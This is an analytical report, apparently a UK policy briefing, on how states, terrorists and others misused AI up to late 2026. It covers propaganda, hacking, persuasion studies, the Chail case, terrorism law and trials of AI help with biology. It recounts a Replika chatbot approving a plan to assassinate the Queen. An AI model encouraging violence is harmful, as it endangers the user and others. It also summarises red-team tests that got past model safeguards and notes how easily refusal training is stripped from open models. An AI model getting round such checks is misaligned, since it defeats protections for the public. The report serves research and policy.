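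Google's investigators also saw a suspected Chinese group use AI agents against a Japanese technology company, and saw hackers linked to China and North Korea use AI to look for security flaws. But the first case they found of attackers using AI to develop an exploit for a previously unknown flaw involved criminals, not a state.

### Propaganda and its audience

The companies have also caught Russia, China and Iran using AI for propaganda. The cases in the table come from Anthropic and from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). Any category in the table is from the Breakout Scale, which runs from One, for content that stays within a single community on one platform, to Six. Category Four means the content reached mainstream media.

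| Campaign | Who ran it, according to the company | What AI did | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi (OpenAI) | People linked to Chinese law enforcement | ChatGPT refused to plan the campaign but was later asked to edit a report on it | Single-digit views for videos; 108 for the most-viewed image on one site |
| Posts for the Rybar network (OpenAI) | A network of Russian origin | Wrote posts and comments in several languages | High Category Three |
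| Criticism of US data centres and tariffs (OpenAI) | Two groups in China, one probably a contractor for provincial governments | Wrote comments and drew cartoons | Category One |
| A fake think tank, the International Burke Institute (OpenAI) | Operators in Russia | Wrote posts promoting the institute | Low Category Three |
| Radio in the Central African Republic (Anthropic) | A Russian working for a state-directed influence operation | Wrote news scripts, staff contracts and forged government documents | Category Four |
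| "Soft war" campaigns (Anthropic) | Three Iranian state propaganda bodies | Wrote campaign plans, false identities and posts | Category Three |

The content that reached the most people usually came from accounts or outlets that already had an audience. In the Rybar case, ChatGPT wrote seven posts in response to one user's request, and OpenAI found six of them on X. One post from an account with over 600,000 followers had more than 150,000 views, while another from an account with 827 followers had 57. The African radio station owed its listeners to the Wagner Group, the Russian mercenary company that had created it in 2017.

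The operators of the fake think tank also relied heavily on older methods. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the think tank's website and found that the operators had copied 34 of them from elsewhere, sometimes adding the wrong author's name. They used ChatGPT for the promotional posts. Few people saw most of these posts, though the operators' Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

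A pro-Russian campaign in Africa had more success, placing articles in real news outlets under the name of an apparently invented scholar. The articles praised Russia and criticised Ukraine, Britain and the United States. The person behind the articles also asked ChatGPT for material about court cases involving British soldiers in Kenya.

Russian state media used Claude to produce stories about Moldova before its parliamentary election in September 2025, including false claims about the president, Maia Sandu. One post that Anthropic matched to Claude's output had about 2,000 views. Sandu's party kept its majority, but the stories' effect on the vote is unknown.

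View counts don't measure whether viewers believed a post, and the companies usually can't track what their users make once it leaves their systems. The low figures are therefore better evidence that these campaigns struggled to find an audience than that AI propaganda cannot persuade. Google's investigators similarly said in May that AI had not given propagandists any "breakthrough capabilities", but they did find a pro-Russian campaign that appeared to have cloned real journalists' voices.

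### Experiments on persuasion

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI can persuade people who are willing to talk to it. Several of the researchers work at AISI. The team asked participants to rate their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, before and after exchanging messages with either an AI model or a human persuader. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes.

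The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and had time to prepare. They moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a non-political chat, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to charity.

AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took a minute and a half each time, while AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had been coached with the AI that had beaten them.

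The result with the limited AI may be more relevant to propaganda, since most of the material in the companies' reports consists of short posts. Still, a state that could hold thousands of conversations at once with the skill of a champion debater would have something no propaganda office has ever had. The participants had agreed to a conversation, though, while a propagandist must first get a stranger to reply. The main results also come from ratings taken straight after the conversation, so they do not show how long the change lasted.

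The experiments suggest that AI persuades well in long conversations, but states have mainly used it to write posts that strangers scroll past. Anthropic found one campaign closer to the experiments, in which people linked to an Iranian opposition movement, not a state, used Claude to imitate a real activist and hold political conversations with the activist's contacts. If Russia or China did this on a large scale, view counts would no longer be a useful measure, because a few hundred private conversations with the right people could matter more than 150,000 views.

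### New abilities, or more speed and volume

Sabin's *How AI is enabling faster, more dangerous cyber warfare* (2026) reported that state-backed hackers were finding new ways to wage war at remarkable speed and scale. The published cases support the claim about speed and scale much better than the claim that the methods were new. Anthropic said that none of the hacking operations in its September report depended on a technique new to defenders. A year earlier, OpenAI had found attackers adding AI to their existing tools, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details expanding efforts to disrupt malicious use of AI* (2025).

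Google's investigators have been less consistent. In November 2025 Google Threat Intelligence Group said that attackers had moved beyond "productivity gains" to a new phase, with malware that used AI to change its behaviour during an attack. Three months later it was again describing "productivity gains", this time in research, deception and malware development. In November 2026 it said in the title of its latest update that activity involving AI agents had crossed "a Significant Threshold". The trend towards agents is real, but Google sells security services, which gives it a reason to keep reporting new phases.

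Russia and China already had skilled hackers and could hire an Arabic speaker, so for them AI mainly makes existing work cheaper and faster. But a spy agency that needs fewer people for each target can also watch a minor activist or break into a small supplier that was not previously worth the effort. Faster work may also overwhelm a defence that used to be adequate. The Russian group's agents, for example, rebuilt its malware after each detection. Anthropic said attackers could now do this faster than defenders could respond, "at least in theory".

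The change is greater for people who never had a state's resources. Townsend (2026) reported in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* that both criminals and states were using AI to automate their attacks and carry out more of them. As the students in Changsha show, intelligence agencies can no longer safely treat a sophisticated attack as a sign that a state was behind it. Britain could blame a government for something a few undergraduates did, or dismiss a state's attack as the work of criminals.

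### What the companies cannot see

A company's threat report covers only the misuse that the company found on its own systems. Anthropic, for example, has analysed 832 accounts that it banned over cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It found them through automated checks and investigations, so the analysis leaves out users who avoided both. A higher total next year could mean more hackers or better detection.

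The published cases are not typical of the misuse that the companies do find, either. Anthropic said it had picked the most notable and novel ones for its September report. Careless users are probably also easier to identify. The Iranian propagandists hid their location with foreign phone numbers but repeatedly told Claude where they worked and what their jobs were, which a disciplined intelligence officer would not do.

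States can also avoid American companies. When ChatGPT refused to help plan the campaign against Takaichi, the Chinese operators apparently went ahead without it. Reports by the user who had asked for that help described an operation with hundreds of staff that ran Chinese models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, on its own machines.

Otto reported Anthropic's finding that two Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot, had secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own. This exposed a request that Anthropic would normally never have seen, containing surveillance footage of a person someone was tracking. The user was probably connected to the Chinese military.

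In the September report, the only misuse of Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, was one case of copying Claude's outputs to train another model. The safeguards on those models may have worked, or Anthropic may have failed to detect some misuse. Either way, the public record of state hacking mostly shows what weaker models could do.

GCHQ and MI6 might know about some operations that the companies miss. If the chiefs shared such secret evidence with the Cabinet in October, ministers may have heard about more capable and careful operations than any in the companies' reports.

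## What terrorists and extremists were doing with AI by autumn 2026

Far less is public about terrorists' use of AI than about states' use. McCallum said MI5 had caught terrorists trying to use AI for reconnaissance and attack methods, but he gave no details. They could have done anything from asking a chatbot for a possible target's opening hours to getting advice they could not have found elsewhere.

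The best public guide to how terrorists use AI is Jonathan Hall, a barrister who was the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation from 2019 to November 2026. The Reviewer has access to officials and sensitive information, and reports on how well the terrorism laws work. *The Terrorism Acts in 2023* (Hall, 2025) includes a long annex on generative AI, which produces text, images and sound. Allen (2025), in *Could Chatbots Seduce Us into Extremism?*, thought that few people other than security specialists would have noticed the report without its AI theme. Much of the annex is about what might happen, because Hall knew of very few real cases.

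### Propaganda and translation

AI has helped extremists most clearly with translation. A group that publishes a magazine in Arabic once needed a competent translator for each new language, and AI now translates the text in seconds. It can also do a graphic designer's work, so a propagandist can manage alone or with a smaller team.

Islamic State supporters were using AI to make propaganda by 2024. Days after gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall near Moscow that March, supporters circulated a video bulletin with an AI-generated newsreader, according to the SITE Intelligence Group, which monitors jihadist media. The bulletin carried their usual message, but the newsreader made it look like a television broadcast without the need for a studio or a presenter whom the police could identify.

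Tech Against Terrorism, a group that helps online platforms remove terrorist material, said in November 2023 that it had archived more than 5,000 AI-generated items from terrorist and extremist channels. The group thought the users were still experimenting. The figure is now three years old and doesn't measure how many people saw or believed the items.

Hall was not convinced that more propaganda would mean more terrorism. Al-Qaeda prizes genuine messages from its leaders and may not want a machine to write them. An audience that suspects everything is fake may also stop trusting real material. He expected the extreme right, whose forums "revel in creative nastiness", to be more enthusiastic about using AI. But those forums already had very persuasive material, such as images glorifying Brenton Tarrant, who murdered 51 people at two mosques in New Zealand in 2019.

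Hall was more worried about moderation. Platforms find much terrorist content by matching it against known files, but AI can produce endless new versions. He called this a "clear and present danger", though he added that many propagandists wouldn't bother, because they can post on unmoderated channels.

### A chatbot that approved of murder

On Christmas Day 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail, then 19, got into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. In the weeks before, he had exchanged thousands of messages with Sarai, a virtual girlfriend he had created on the companion app Replika. When he told Sarai he believed his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, the chatbot replied, "That's very wise". In October 2023 a judge sentenced him to nine years for treason.

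Sarai did not give him the idea. Prosecutors said that before he joined the app, he had applied for jobs with the Ministry of Defence police and the army to get close to the royal family. He was also seriously mentally ill, and he did not need technical advice from a chatbot to carry a crossbow.

Sarai, a chatbot he treated as a girlfriend, gave him approval at any hour. A search engine can't do that. An extremist he had met online could have, but might also have lost interest, told him to stop or turned out to be a police officer. The case is decent evidence that a chatbot can encourage an attacker. It is very weak evidence that a chatbot can turn someone into one, because nobody can say whether he would have gone to Windsor without Sarai.

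Hall wrote that this was the only case he knew of, in Britain or elsewhere, in which a chatbot seemed to have discussed planning an attack. He usually gives the Home Secretary a draft in November, so he probably wrote that before two bombings in the United States in 2025.

He also tried some chatbots and found "terrorist" characters, available to anyone and presented as satire, that would promote terrorism. Most of what they produced depended on the user, and a bot playing Osama bin Laden would give a recipe for lemon sponge if asked. He knew of no chatbot built to radicalise people.

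His main concern was what he called a closed loop, in which a lonely person who already wants extreme answers talks only to a chatbot. People on an extremist forum argue, show off and get bored, whereas a chatbot focuses entirely on one user and tends to agree with them.

Hall noted a suggestion that chatbots might instead dissuade extremists, and some evidence supports this. In a 2024 study in *Science*, Thomas Costello and colleagues had 2,190 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they believed with an AI model told to argue against it. Their belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the change lasted at least two months. The participants were paid volunteers, not people planning violence, and companies do not design companion apps to contradict their users.

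### Planning an attack

On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a serving American special forces soldier, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, just before it exploded. Seven people had minor injuries. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives. The local sheriff knew of no earlier case in the United States of someone using ChatGPT to help build a device. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him information already available online and warned him against illegal activity.

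If OpenAI was right, the chatbot saved an experienced soldier some searching. The FBI treated the explosion as a suicide and found no link to any terrorist group, so the case is also weak evidence about terrorism.

The second bombing is closer to what McCallum described. On 17 May 2025 Guy Bartkus blew up a car outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four people. The FBI called it terrorism. According to court documents, Bartkus had researched explosives with an AI chat program. But prosecutors also accused another man, Daniel Park, of sending him large amounts of chemicals and spending two weeks at his house experimenting with him. Park died in custody before trial, so no jury tested the evidence.

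On that account, Bartkus's human accomplice gave him something no chatbot could. The chatbot would still have mattered a great deal if it had corrected a mistake that would otherwise have stopped him, but no public evidence shows whether it did.

In January 2024 Gabriel Weimann and colleagues reported that about half of their 2,250 attempts to get extremist-related help from five chatbots had succeeded. Laboratory tests like this do not establish what terrorists and extremists were doing with AI by autumn 2026. The models tested are long out of date, and a chatbot's answer may be wrong or no better than a web page.

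Hall thought that help with planning would probably be "incremental rather than dramatic", and most useful to people acting alone. His reasons were that chatbots make things up, their safeguards take time to get around, and a careful terrorist would not want to type a plan into a company's website. He said the last reason would hold until models that run offline were readily available.

They now are, and the best open-weight models are only months behind the closed ones. The largest open models need expensive hardware, but smaller ones run on a good home computer. Hall's reassurance is therefore weaker than when he wrote it.

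Most of the recent attackers in Britain would have had little use for technical advice. Hall counted two completed terrorist attacks in Great Britain in 2023. In *The Terrorism Acts in 2024*, Hall (2026) counted one for 2024, excluding an alleged attack on a defence company that was still before the courts. All three attackers used knives. If AI made attacks like these more likely, it would probably do so by encouraging the attacker.

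More ambitious plotters usually need weapons or other materials as well as information. In May 2024 police broke up a plot by followers of Islamic State to shoot Jews in Britain, and juries convicted the plotters in December 2025. They had been trying to get guns from a man who was an undercover officer. A chatbot would not have got them the guns, so they would still have had to trust a supplier.

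### Drones

McCallum's remark that AI-enabled drones brought "a new twist" is harder to match to a case than his other claims about terrorism. British courts have dealt with a terrorist drone, though not one known to use AI. Mohamad Al Bared, an engineering student from Coventry, designed and built a drone to carry a bomb or chemical weapon for Islamic State. A jury convicted him in 2023, and he received a life sentence with a minimum of 20 years. Nothing reported from his trial suggests that the drone could find a target by itself. Human operators flew Islamic State's own drones in Iraq and Syria.

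AI software that steers a drone onto its target replaces a skilled pilot and makes jamming less effective, whereas a chatbot offers advice that a plotter can often get elsewhere. Russia and Ukraine already use such software in their war, so terrorists would only have to copy or buy it.

Hall left autonomous weapons and AI agents out of his AI annex. In his next report, he wrote that there was arguably a stronger case for tighter control of drones than for a new law that makes larger venues prepare for terrorist attacks. He wanted better compliance with existing rules and more openness about who owns and flies drones. Tighter control is difficult because the government also wants a drone industry. A register of owners might deter someone who buys a drone in a shop, but it would do little to stop someone who 3D-prints one at home.

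### What the law covers

Hall found that British law already criminalised most terrorist uses of AI, because the offences depend on what a person intends, publishes or possesses, whatever tool they use. The exceptions mostly involve chatbots.

| What someone does | Terrorism offence, in Hall's view? |
|---|---|
| Translates an al-Qaeda magazine with AI in order to circulate it | Yes |
| Asks a chatbot for help while intending to carry out an attack | Yes |
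| Builds a model to produce attack instructions, intending to help terrorists | Yes |
| Urges a chatbot to support terrorism, in a private conversation | No |
| Builds a chatbot to radicalise lonely people | Rarely, if ever |
| Releases a general-purpose chatbot that terrorists later misuse | No, in almost all cases |

The fifth row is the strangest because a chatbot is not a person, so no one can conspire with it or encourage it to commit a crime. A private conversation with one publishes nothing to anyone else. The user therefore commits no terrorism offence unless they start preparing an attack or keep instructions for one. If the user has committed no offence, the chatbot's maker has not helped anyone to commit one. A human who had seriously told Chail that killing the Queen was wise could have faced prosecution for encouraging murder.

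Hall also saw a problem if fewer plotters need to keep manuals because they can ask a chatbot. Possessing information useful to a terrorist is an offence even if the owner has no plan, which lets police step in early. Charges over documents and support for banned groups dominated the terrorism prosecutions of 2024. A saved chatbot answer might still count as terrorist information, but not every exchange would. AI might therefore help plotters more by leaving less evidence on their laptops than by giving them better advice. This applies less to commercial chatbots, since investigators in both American cases found out what the bombers had asked.

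To close the gap in the law on chatbots, Hall considered an offence like the one for hacking tools, which makes it a crime to make or supply one even if nobody has used it. He doubted that prosecutors could prove that someone had designed a chatbot to produce terrorist content, which the law defines narrowly. He preferred an offence of making a program designed to stir up hatred over race, religion or sexuality. That would cover most terrorist propaganda without labelling a programmer a terrorist.

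He took seriously the objections that the makers may live abroad, that the law might scare off legitimate developers, and that terrorists exploit every technology, such as vans. He admitted there was little evidence of an existing problem for a new law to solve. But he also thought Parliament had been far too slow to respond to the internet, and that a law might persuade companies to keep terrorist chatbots away from the public.

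### What Parliament enacted

The Home Secretary replied in December 2025 in *Response to the 2023 annual report* (Mahmood, 2025). She accepted that terrorism law was hard to apply to AI developers and agreed to include Hall's recommendation in the Home Office's work on AI legislation. She promised only to consider the offence and gave no date.

In March 2026 the government instead added a clause to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers change the Online Safety Act by regulation to deal with illegal AI-generated content and the use of AI to commit serious offences. In a note published the next day, *Round 2* (2026), Hall called the powers "extremely wide". MPs and peers would each vote only once on a change and could not amend it. The clause did not make it illegal to possess or share AI tools designed to create illegal content.

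On 18 March the House of Lords voted to make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produced certain content, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026). This went further than the government, which preferred to regulate the companies.

The Bill became law that spring. The government's factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, lists the power to bring more chatbots under the Online Safety Act. Ministers had still not used that power by mid-October. The factsheet lists no offence of making a terrorist chatbot or one that stirs up hatred, though it may leave out narrower provisions.

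It does list offences like those Hall had in mind, but for other tools. Parliament banned AI models optimised to produce child sexual abuse images, and made it a crime to supply software that generates fake nude pictures of real people. MPs and peers were evidently willing to outlaw a tool because of its purpose. The likely obstacle to Hall's idea is that encouraging terrorism is much harder to define than a fake nude.

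The Act also created youth diversion orders, which courts can use to steer people aged 21 and under away from terrorism. Hall had recommended something similar years earlier, before he wrote about chatbots. These orders may be the most useful part of the Act against chatbot radicalisation, because they target the young person and require no proof about the software.

Hall was still unhappy in July, when he said in a speech, *Disinformation v Emotional Manipulation* (2026), that campaigners, newspapers and a group of peers were changing the rules for the internet while the government and civil service "appear flat-footed". The Home Office announced the appointment of his successor, the former judge Rupert Jones, on 16 November 2026.

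### How much proof to wait for

The known cases fit fairly well with the view that AI has only made it cheaper and easier for terrorists and extremists to do what they already did. Chail had an old obsession, Livelsberger had years of military experience and Bartkus had a willing accomplice, and each of these mattered more than a chatbot. Islamic State was producing propaganda before it used AI-generated newsreaders. On this view, MI5 should treat AI much as it treats encrypted messaging, as something that plotters now use.

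The objection is that a preventive agency can't wait for a successful attack as proof. Court cases also lag far behind the technology. Chail talked to Sarai a year before ChatGPT existed, and both American bombers used AI well before the 2026 models were released. If a model did help an amateur past a difficult step in summer 2026, the public might not learn of it until a trial in 2027 or 2028.

The modest view better describes what has happened so far, and no public evidence supports the claim that AI has already made terrorists much more dangerous. But it is a poor guide to the next few years, because the models that anyone can download are improving quickly. That is a good reason for MI5 to watch closely and for Parliament to fix obvious gaps. It is a weaker reason for sweeping powers, because almost any harm is possible.

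MI5 could help settle the argument without exposing its sources. When officers seize a plotter's phone or laptop, they can sometimes read what the plotter asked a chatbot and check whether the answer corrected a mistake. McCallum has already said publicly how many late-stage plots have been stopped since 2020. He could also say in how many of them the plotters used AI, and in how many it made a difference.

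## Whether AI makes biological weapons easier to build

It is not known whether the intelligence chiefs raised biological weapons with the Cabinet. McCallum said publicly that they were his greatest worry about the misuse of AI, but that what he feared had not yet happened. Because there is no attack to study, most of the evidence comes from experiments.

### What a weapon needs besides knowledge

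Making and using a biological weapon takes knowledge, practical skill, materials, equipment and a means of delivery. AI helps most with knowledge, because a model can find scientific papers and explain them to someone who could not have understood them alone. It helps less with skill, because a user can describe or photograph a failed experiment and ask what went wrong, but still has to do the work by hand. A chatbot can't supply materials or equipment, and its advice about delivery can't replace real-world testing, during which the maker might get caught or fall ill.

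Past attacks suggest that money and some scientific training are not enough to build an effective biological weapon. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had both in the 1990s, but its attempts at biological attacks caused no known deaths. Its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway, which killed 13 people, used a chemical weapon. By contrast, the FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001 came from a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, though he died before prosecutors could charge him.

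McCallum also mentioned entirely new pathogens, which depend less on chatbots than on specialised models that learn from genetic data. In September 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported that they had made working viruses from genomes designed by such a model. *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) argued for building several layers of defence now, before anyone shows that AI-enabled weapons work. That is sensible, but the experiment is weak evidence about what a terrorist could do, because the viruses infect bacteria, not people, and were made by experts with a good laboratory.

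### Models against expert virologists

The best-known test of general-purpose models in this field is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the American non-profit SecureBio and its partners published in April 2025. Its 322 questions cover practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists averaged about 22 per cent on questions in their own specialities, even with internet access. OpenAI's o3, then a leading model, scored about 44 per cent.

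AISI found much the same with its own questions. People with PhDs or similar experience scored 38 per cent in biology, and the best models of 2025 did about 60 per cent better. On questions about why an experiment had failed, the experts scored 44 per cent and the best models did almost 90 per cent better. The tests covered models released up to October 2025.

These results show that models give good advice, but virologists who score 22 per cent on a very hard exam still run successful laboratories. They can repeat an experiment, ask a colleague or notice that something is wrong. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner (2026) drew on about 15 years in and around biodefence to examine how far such scores are from measuring real danger.

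Writing instructions for an experiment is closer to real work than answering questions. AISI first saw models produce workable instructions in late 2024, and had some of the instructions tested in a laboratory. It also compared non-experts who used AI to write instructions for a virology procedure with others who had only the internet. The odds of writing workable instructions were 4.7 times higher with AI. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this does not mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. The models still struggled to complete one genetic design task from start to finish.

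### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test of whether AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. The test took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The researchers, most of whom worked at the research organisation Active Site, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They gave 77 of them both AI and the internet, and the other 76 the internet alone.

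The novices had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks that together resembled producing a virus. The virus they worked with is not known to cause disease. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to choose. Those with AI could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 added near the end. The developers' filters for dangerous biology were switched off.

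AI made no clear difference to the main result. Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6 per cent). AI seemed to help more with growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded with it and 55 per cent without. The novices with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62.

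The trial had only nine successes, too few to settle much. The researchers had planned for about 40 per cent of the AI group and 19 per cent of the others to finish, and both groups fell far short. They calculated that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The results make an enormous effect from mid-2025 models unlikely, but the trial could easily have missed a moderate one.

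The novices also worked in conditions unlike a terrorist's. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, which a plotter would have to obtain without attracting attention, but they were not allowed to study at home and had to stop after eight weeks. One funder was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the models' makers. It advised on the study's design but had no authority over it.

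### Bad hands or bad advice

The reason AI helped the novices so little matters more for the future than the result itself. Better models could change the result a lot if the novices failed because the models misled them, but would change little if the novices failed because they were clumsy.

There is evidence for both explanations. The novices in both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, probably because a video shows the hand movements. But Hong and colleagues found that the models often gave wrong answers about genetic sequences and materials. SecureBio and the research organisation RAND later reviewed the participants' conversations with the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reported that bad advice was frequent, so lack of practical skill was not the only obstacle. It also reported that models from 2026 gave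 more accurate advice.

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people gain through practice and cannot easily write down. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest forms of biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills, and that security experts rely too heavily on attackers lacking those skills.

The Active Site trial provides evidence both for and against their view. More than half of the novices without AI managed to grow cells, which was supposed to be hard to learn without a teacher. But almost everyone failed to complete the core tasks, even with a laboratory provided. More accurate advice would probably have helped some of these people, but any estimate of how many will be a guess until someone repeats the trial with current models.

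### Newer models and more skilled users

Most other trials have tested planning or answering questions, which is cheaper and safer than laboratory work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists trials going back to 2023 (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). The early ones, including a RAND study with 15 teams and an Anthropic study with 30 experts, found no significant benefit from AI, but later ones often found a significant benefit.

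| Trial | Who took part | Type of task | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | Planning | Not named | No significant difference |
| Anthropic, 2024 | 30 experts | Mixed CBRN tasks | Claude 3 | No significant difference |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Participants with and without AI | Planning | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Scores 2.5 times as high with Opus 4, 1.7 times with Sonnet 4 |
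| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) | 57 novices | Questions and coding | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and others | About 5% correct without AI, over 17% with it |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 novices | Laboratory work | Leading models of mid-2025 | 6.6% finished without AI, 5.2% with it |

The 57 novices took several tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test, on which they scored about 28 per cent with AI and 5 per cent without. The score with AI is above the expert virologists' average, though the two studies may have marked answers differently. But it is well below what o3 had scored alone, which suggests that the novices sometimes ignored or misunderstood good advice.

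The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) also finds that AI helps a lot with computer work but only a little with laboratory work. This difference may not last, since nearly all of the evidence comes from models that were more than a year old by autumn 2026.

For its April 2026 report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked PhD-level biologists to plan work relevant to a biological catastrophe. They averaged 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone, though the assessors did not consider even the best plans fully workable. The result is important because trained biologists are the people most likely to turn good advice into something that works. No published trial appears to have compared their laboratory work with and without AI.

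Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, describes a trial in which the AI company compared the help novices got from its new model, Beam, with the help they got from the open-weight Kimi K3. Each novice wrote a plan, which assessors checked for 14 elements it should contain. The trial was too small to produce statistically significant results, and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory.

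The comparison can help Reflection judge whether releasing Beam would add to the danger, but it can't show how dangerous Kimi K3 already is. If every developer compares its model only with the last downloadable one, the risk could grow a little with each release and no company would appear responsible.

### Terrorists or trained scientists

The day after McCallum's speech, the Guardian's science editor, Ian Sample, published an explainer on whether AI could change the threat from biological weapons. Constantin reported that Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity expert at King's College London, told Sample that well-resourced groups and states were the more immediate concern. Lentzos said that AI "amplifies expertise that is already there" rather than replacing it, and that know-how, materials, equipment and delivery were still big barriers.

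McCallum's warning about unsophisticated terrorists concerned AI in general, and he may not have had biology in mind. If he did, the public evidence supports Lentzos's view for now. AI gave little help to the novices in the Active Site trial but helped the biologists in Anthropic's test a good deal.

Anthropic's September threat report gives her some further support. It described five cases between December 2025 and August 2026 in which people used Claude for biological work that could have been applied to weapons. Kaelber's *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (2026) reported that the users hid their country and asked for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. People who ask for such help probably have some training already. But EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic did not say the users meant harm. They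 might have hidden their location only because Anthropic does not offer Claude where they live.

Sample also turned to Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. In a 2024 paper, he and his co-authors called for the US government to oversee the most concerning biological AI models and review them before release, much as it already controls sensitive research. Their proposal addresses Lentzos's concern better than McCallum's, because specialised biological models are mostly useful to people who understand biology. It would do little about someone with no training who asks a general chatbot for help.

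MI5 still has good reasons to worry about terrorists. A state that used a disease as a weapon could infect its own people and would risk retaliation, but those risks might not deter an extremist who expects to die. Novices also far outnumber virologists, so a small improvement in a novice's chances could matter if enough of them tried. A terrorist group might also recruit one person with relevant training, and AI could then help that person with the parts of biology they had never studied. Both Lentzos's warning and McCallum's would apply to such a group.

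Governments have fewer ways to deal with hostile states. The Biological Weapons Convention bans countries from making, stockpiling or using these weapons, but it has no inspectors to check that they comply. A United Nations working group on strengthening the convention was due to meet in Geneva from 7 to 11 December 2026.

### How long safeguards hold

Besides training their models to refuse harmful requests, some developers run a second AI system that reads the conversation and blocks harmful answers. They have put particular effort into these safeguards for biology. AISI tested two models, which it did not name, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. Its experts got past the first model's safeguards in 10 minutes using a publicly known method. Getting past the second model's safeguards took them more than seven hours, and they had to invent a new method.

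That is a large improvement, but AISI still got past the safeguards, as it had with every system it had tested. The answers it obtained were almost as accurate as those from a similar model without safeguards. Seven hours is not long for a group that has spent months on a plot. But it might be long enough for the company to notice and ban the account, and AISI expected a novice to take far longer than its experts had.

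Stricter safeguards can also hinder legitimate research, because a vaccine researcher and a terrorist may ask similar questions. A company could give fuller access only to known scientists. This would help against unsophisticated attackers, but not against a trained scientist working at a legitimate laboratory, like the one the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters.

None of these safeguards works well on open-weight models. AISI found that removing a model's refusal training took few resources, and the developer can't repair a weakness in copies already downloaded. One possible answer is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. AISI reported early signs that this could work without making the model worse at other things, but was unsure how well it would work in practice.

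The best open-weight models trail closed models by only a few months in cyber tests. If the same is true in biology, anyone can now download a better model than those the novices used in the Active Site trial in 2025. The trial's mildly reassuring result would then be weak evidence even about open-weight models, whose use nobody can monitor.

Companies and universities also limit access to some specialised biological AI tools by publishing only part of how the tools work. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test that AISI built with SecureBio to see whether AI agents can recreate such tools from the limited information available. If they can, keeping a tool private will give less protection than its makers expect.

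### Screening DNA orders

Scientists often buy DNA by sending a sequence to a company that makes it. A company that screens its orders compares each sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and toxins, and checks that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. This protection does not depend on which AI model the customer used or whether that model still had safeguards.

Britain does not require companies to screen customers or orders. Guidance issued in October 2024 recommends that they screen both, but EconoTimes reported in October 2026 that the guidance was voluntary and that the government still described a legal requirement as an option. Under a voluntary system, a malicious buyer can look for a company that does not take part, and careful companies have to pay for checks that their competitors can skip.

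In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that screening software often failed to recognise their genes. The researchers warned the software's makers before publishing, and the updated versions caught most, but not all, of the redesigned genes. Screening software will need regular updates, as antivirus software does.

A British law requiring companies to screen DNA orders would not cover companies abroad, and it would do little to stop a state that can make its own DNA. It could still stop an amateur who has to order DNA from a company, because better advice from a chatbot is not enough to get past the company's checks. If ministers share McCallum's fear of unsophisticated attackers, compulsory screening is one of the clearest measures they could take, and they would not have to wait for proof that AI has already helped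 such an attacker.

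## Late October to December 2026: attacks, warnings and calls for an international agreement

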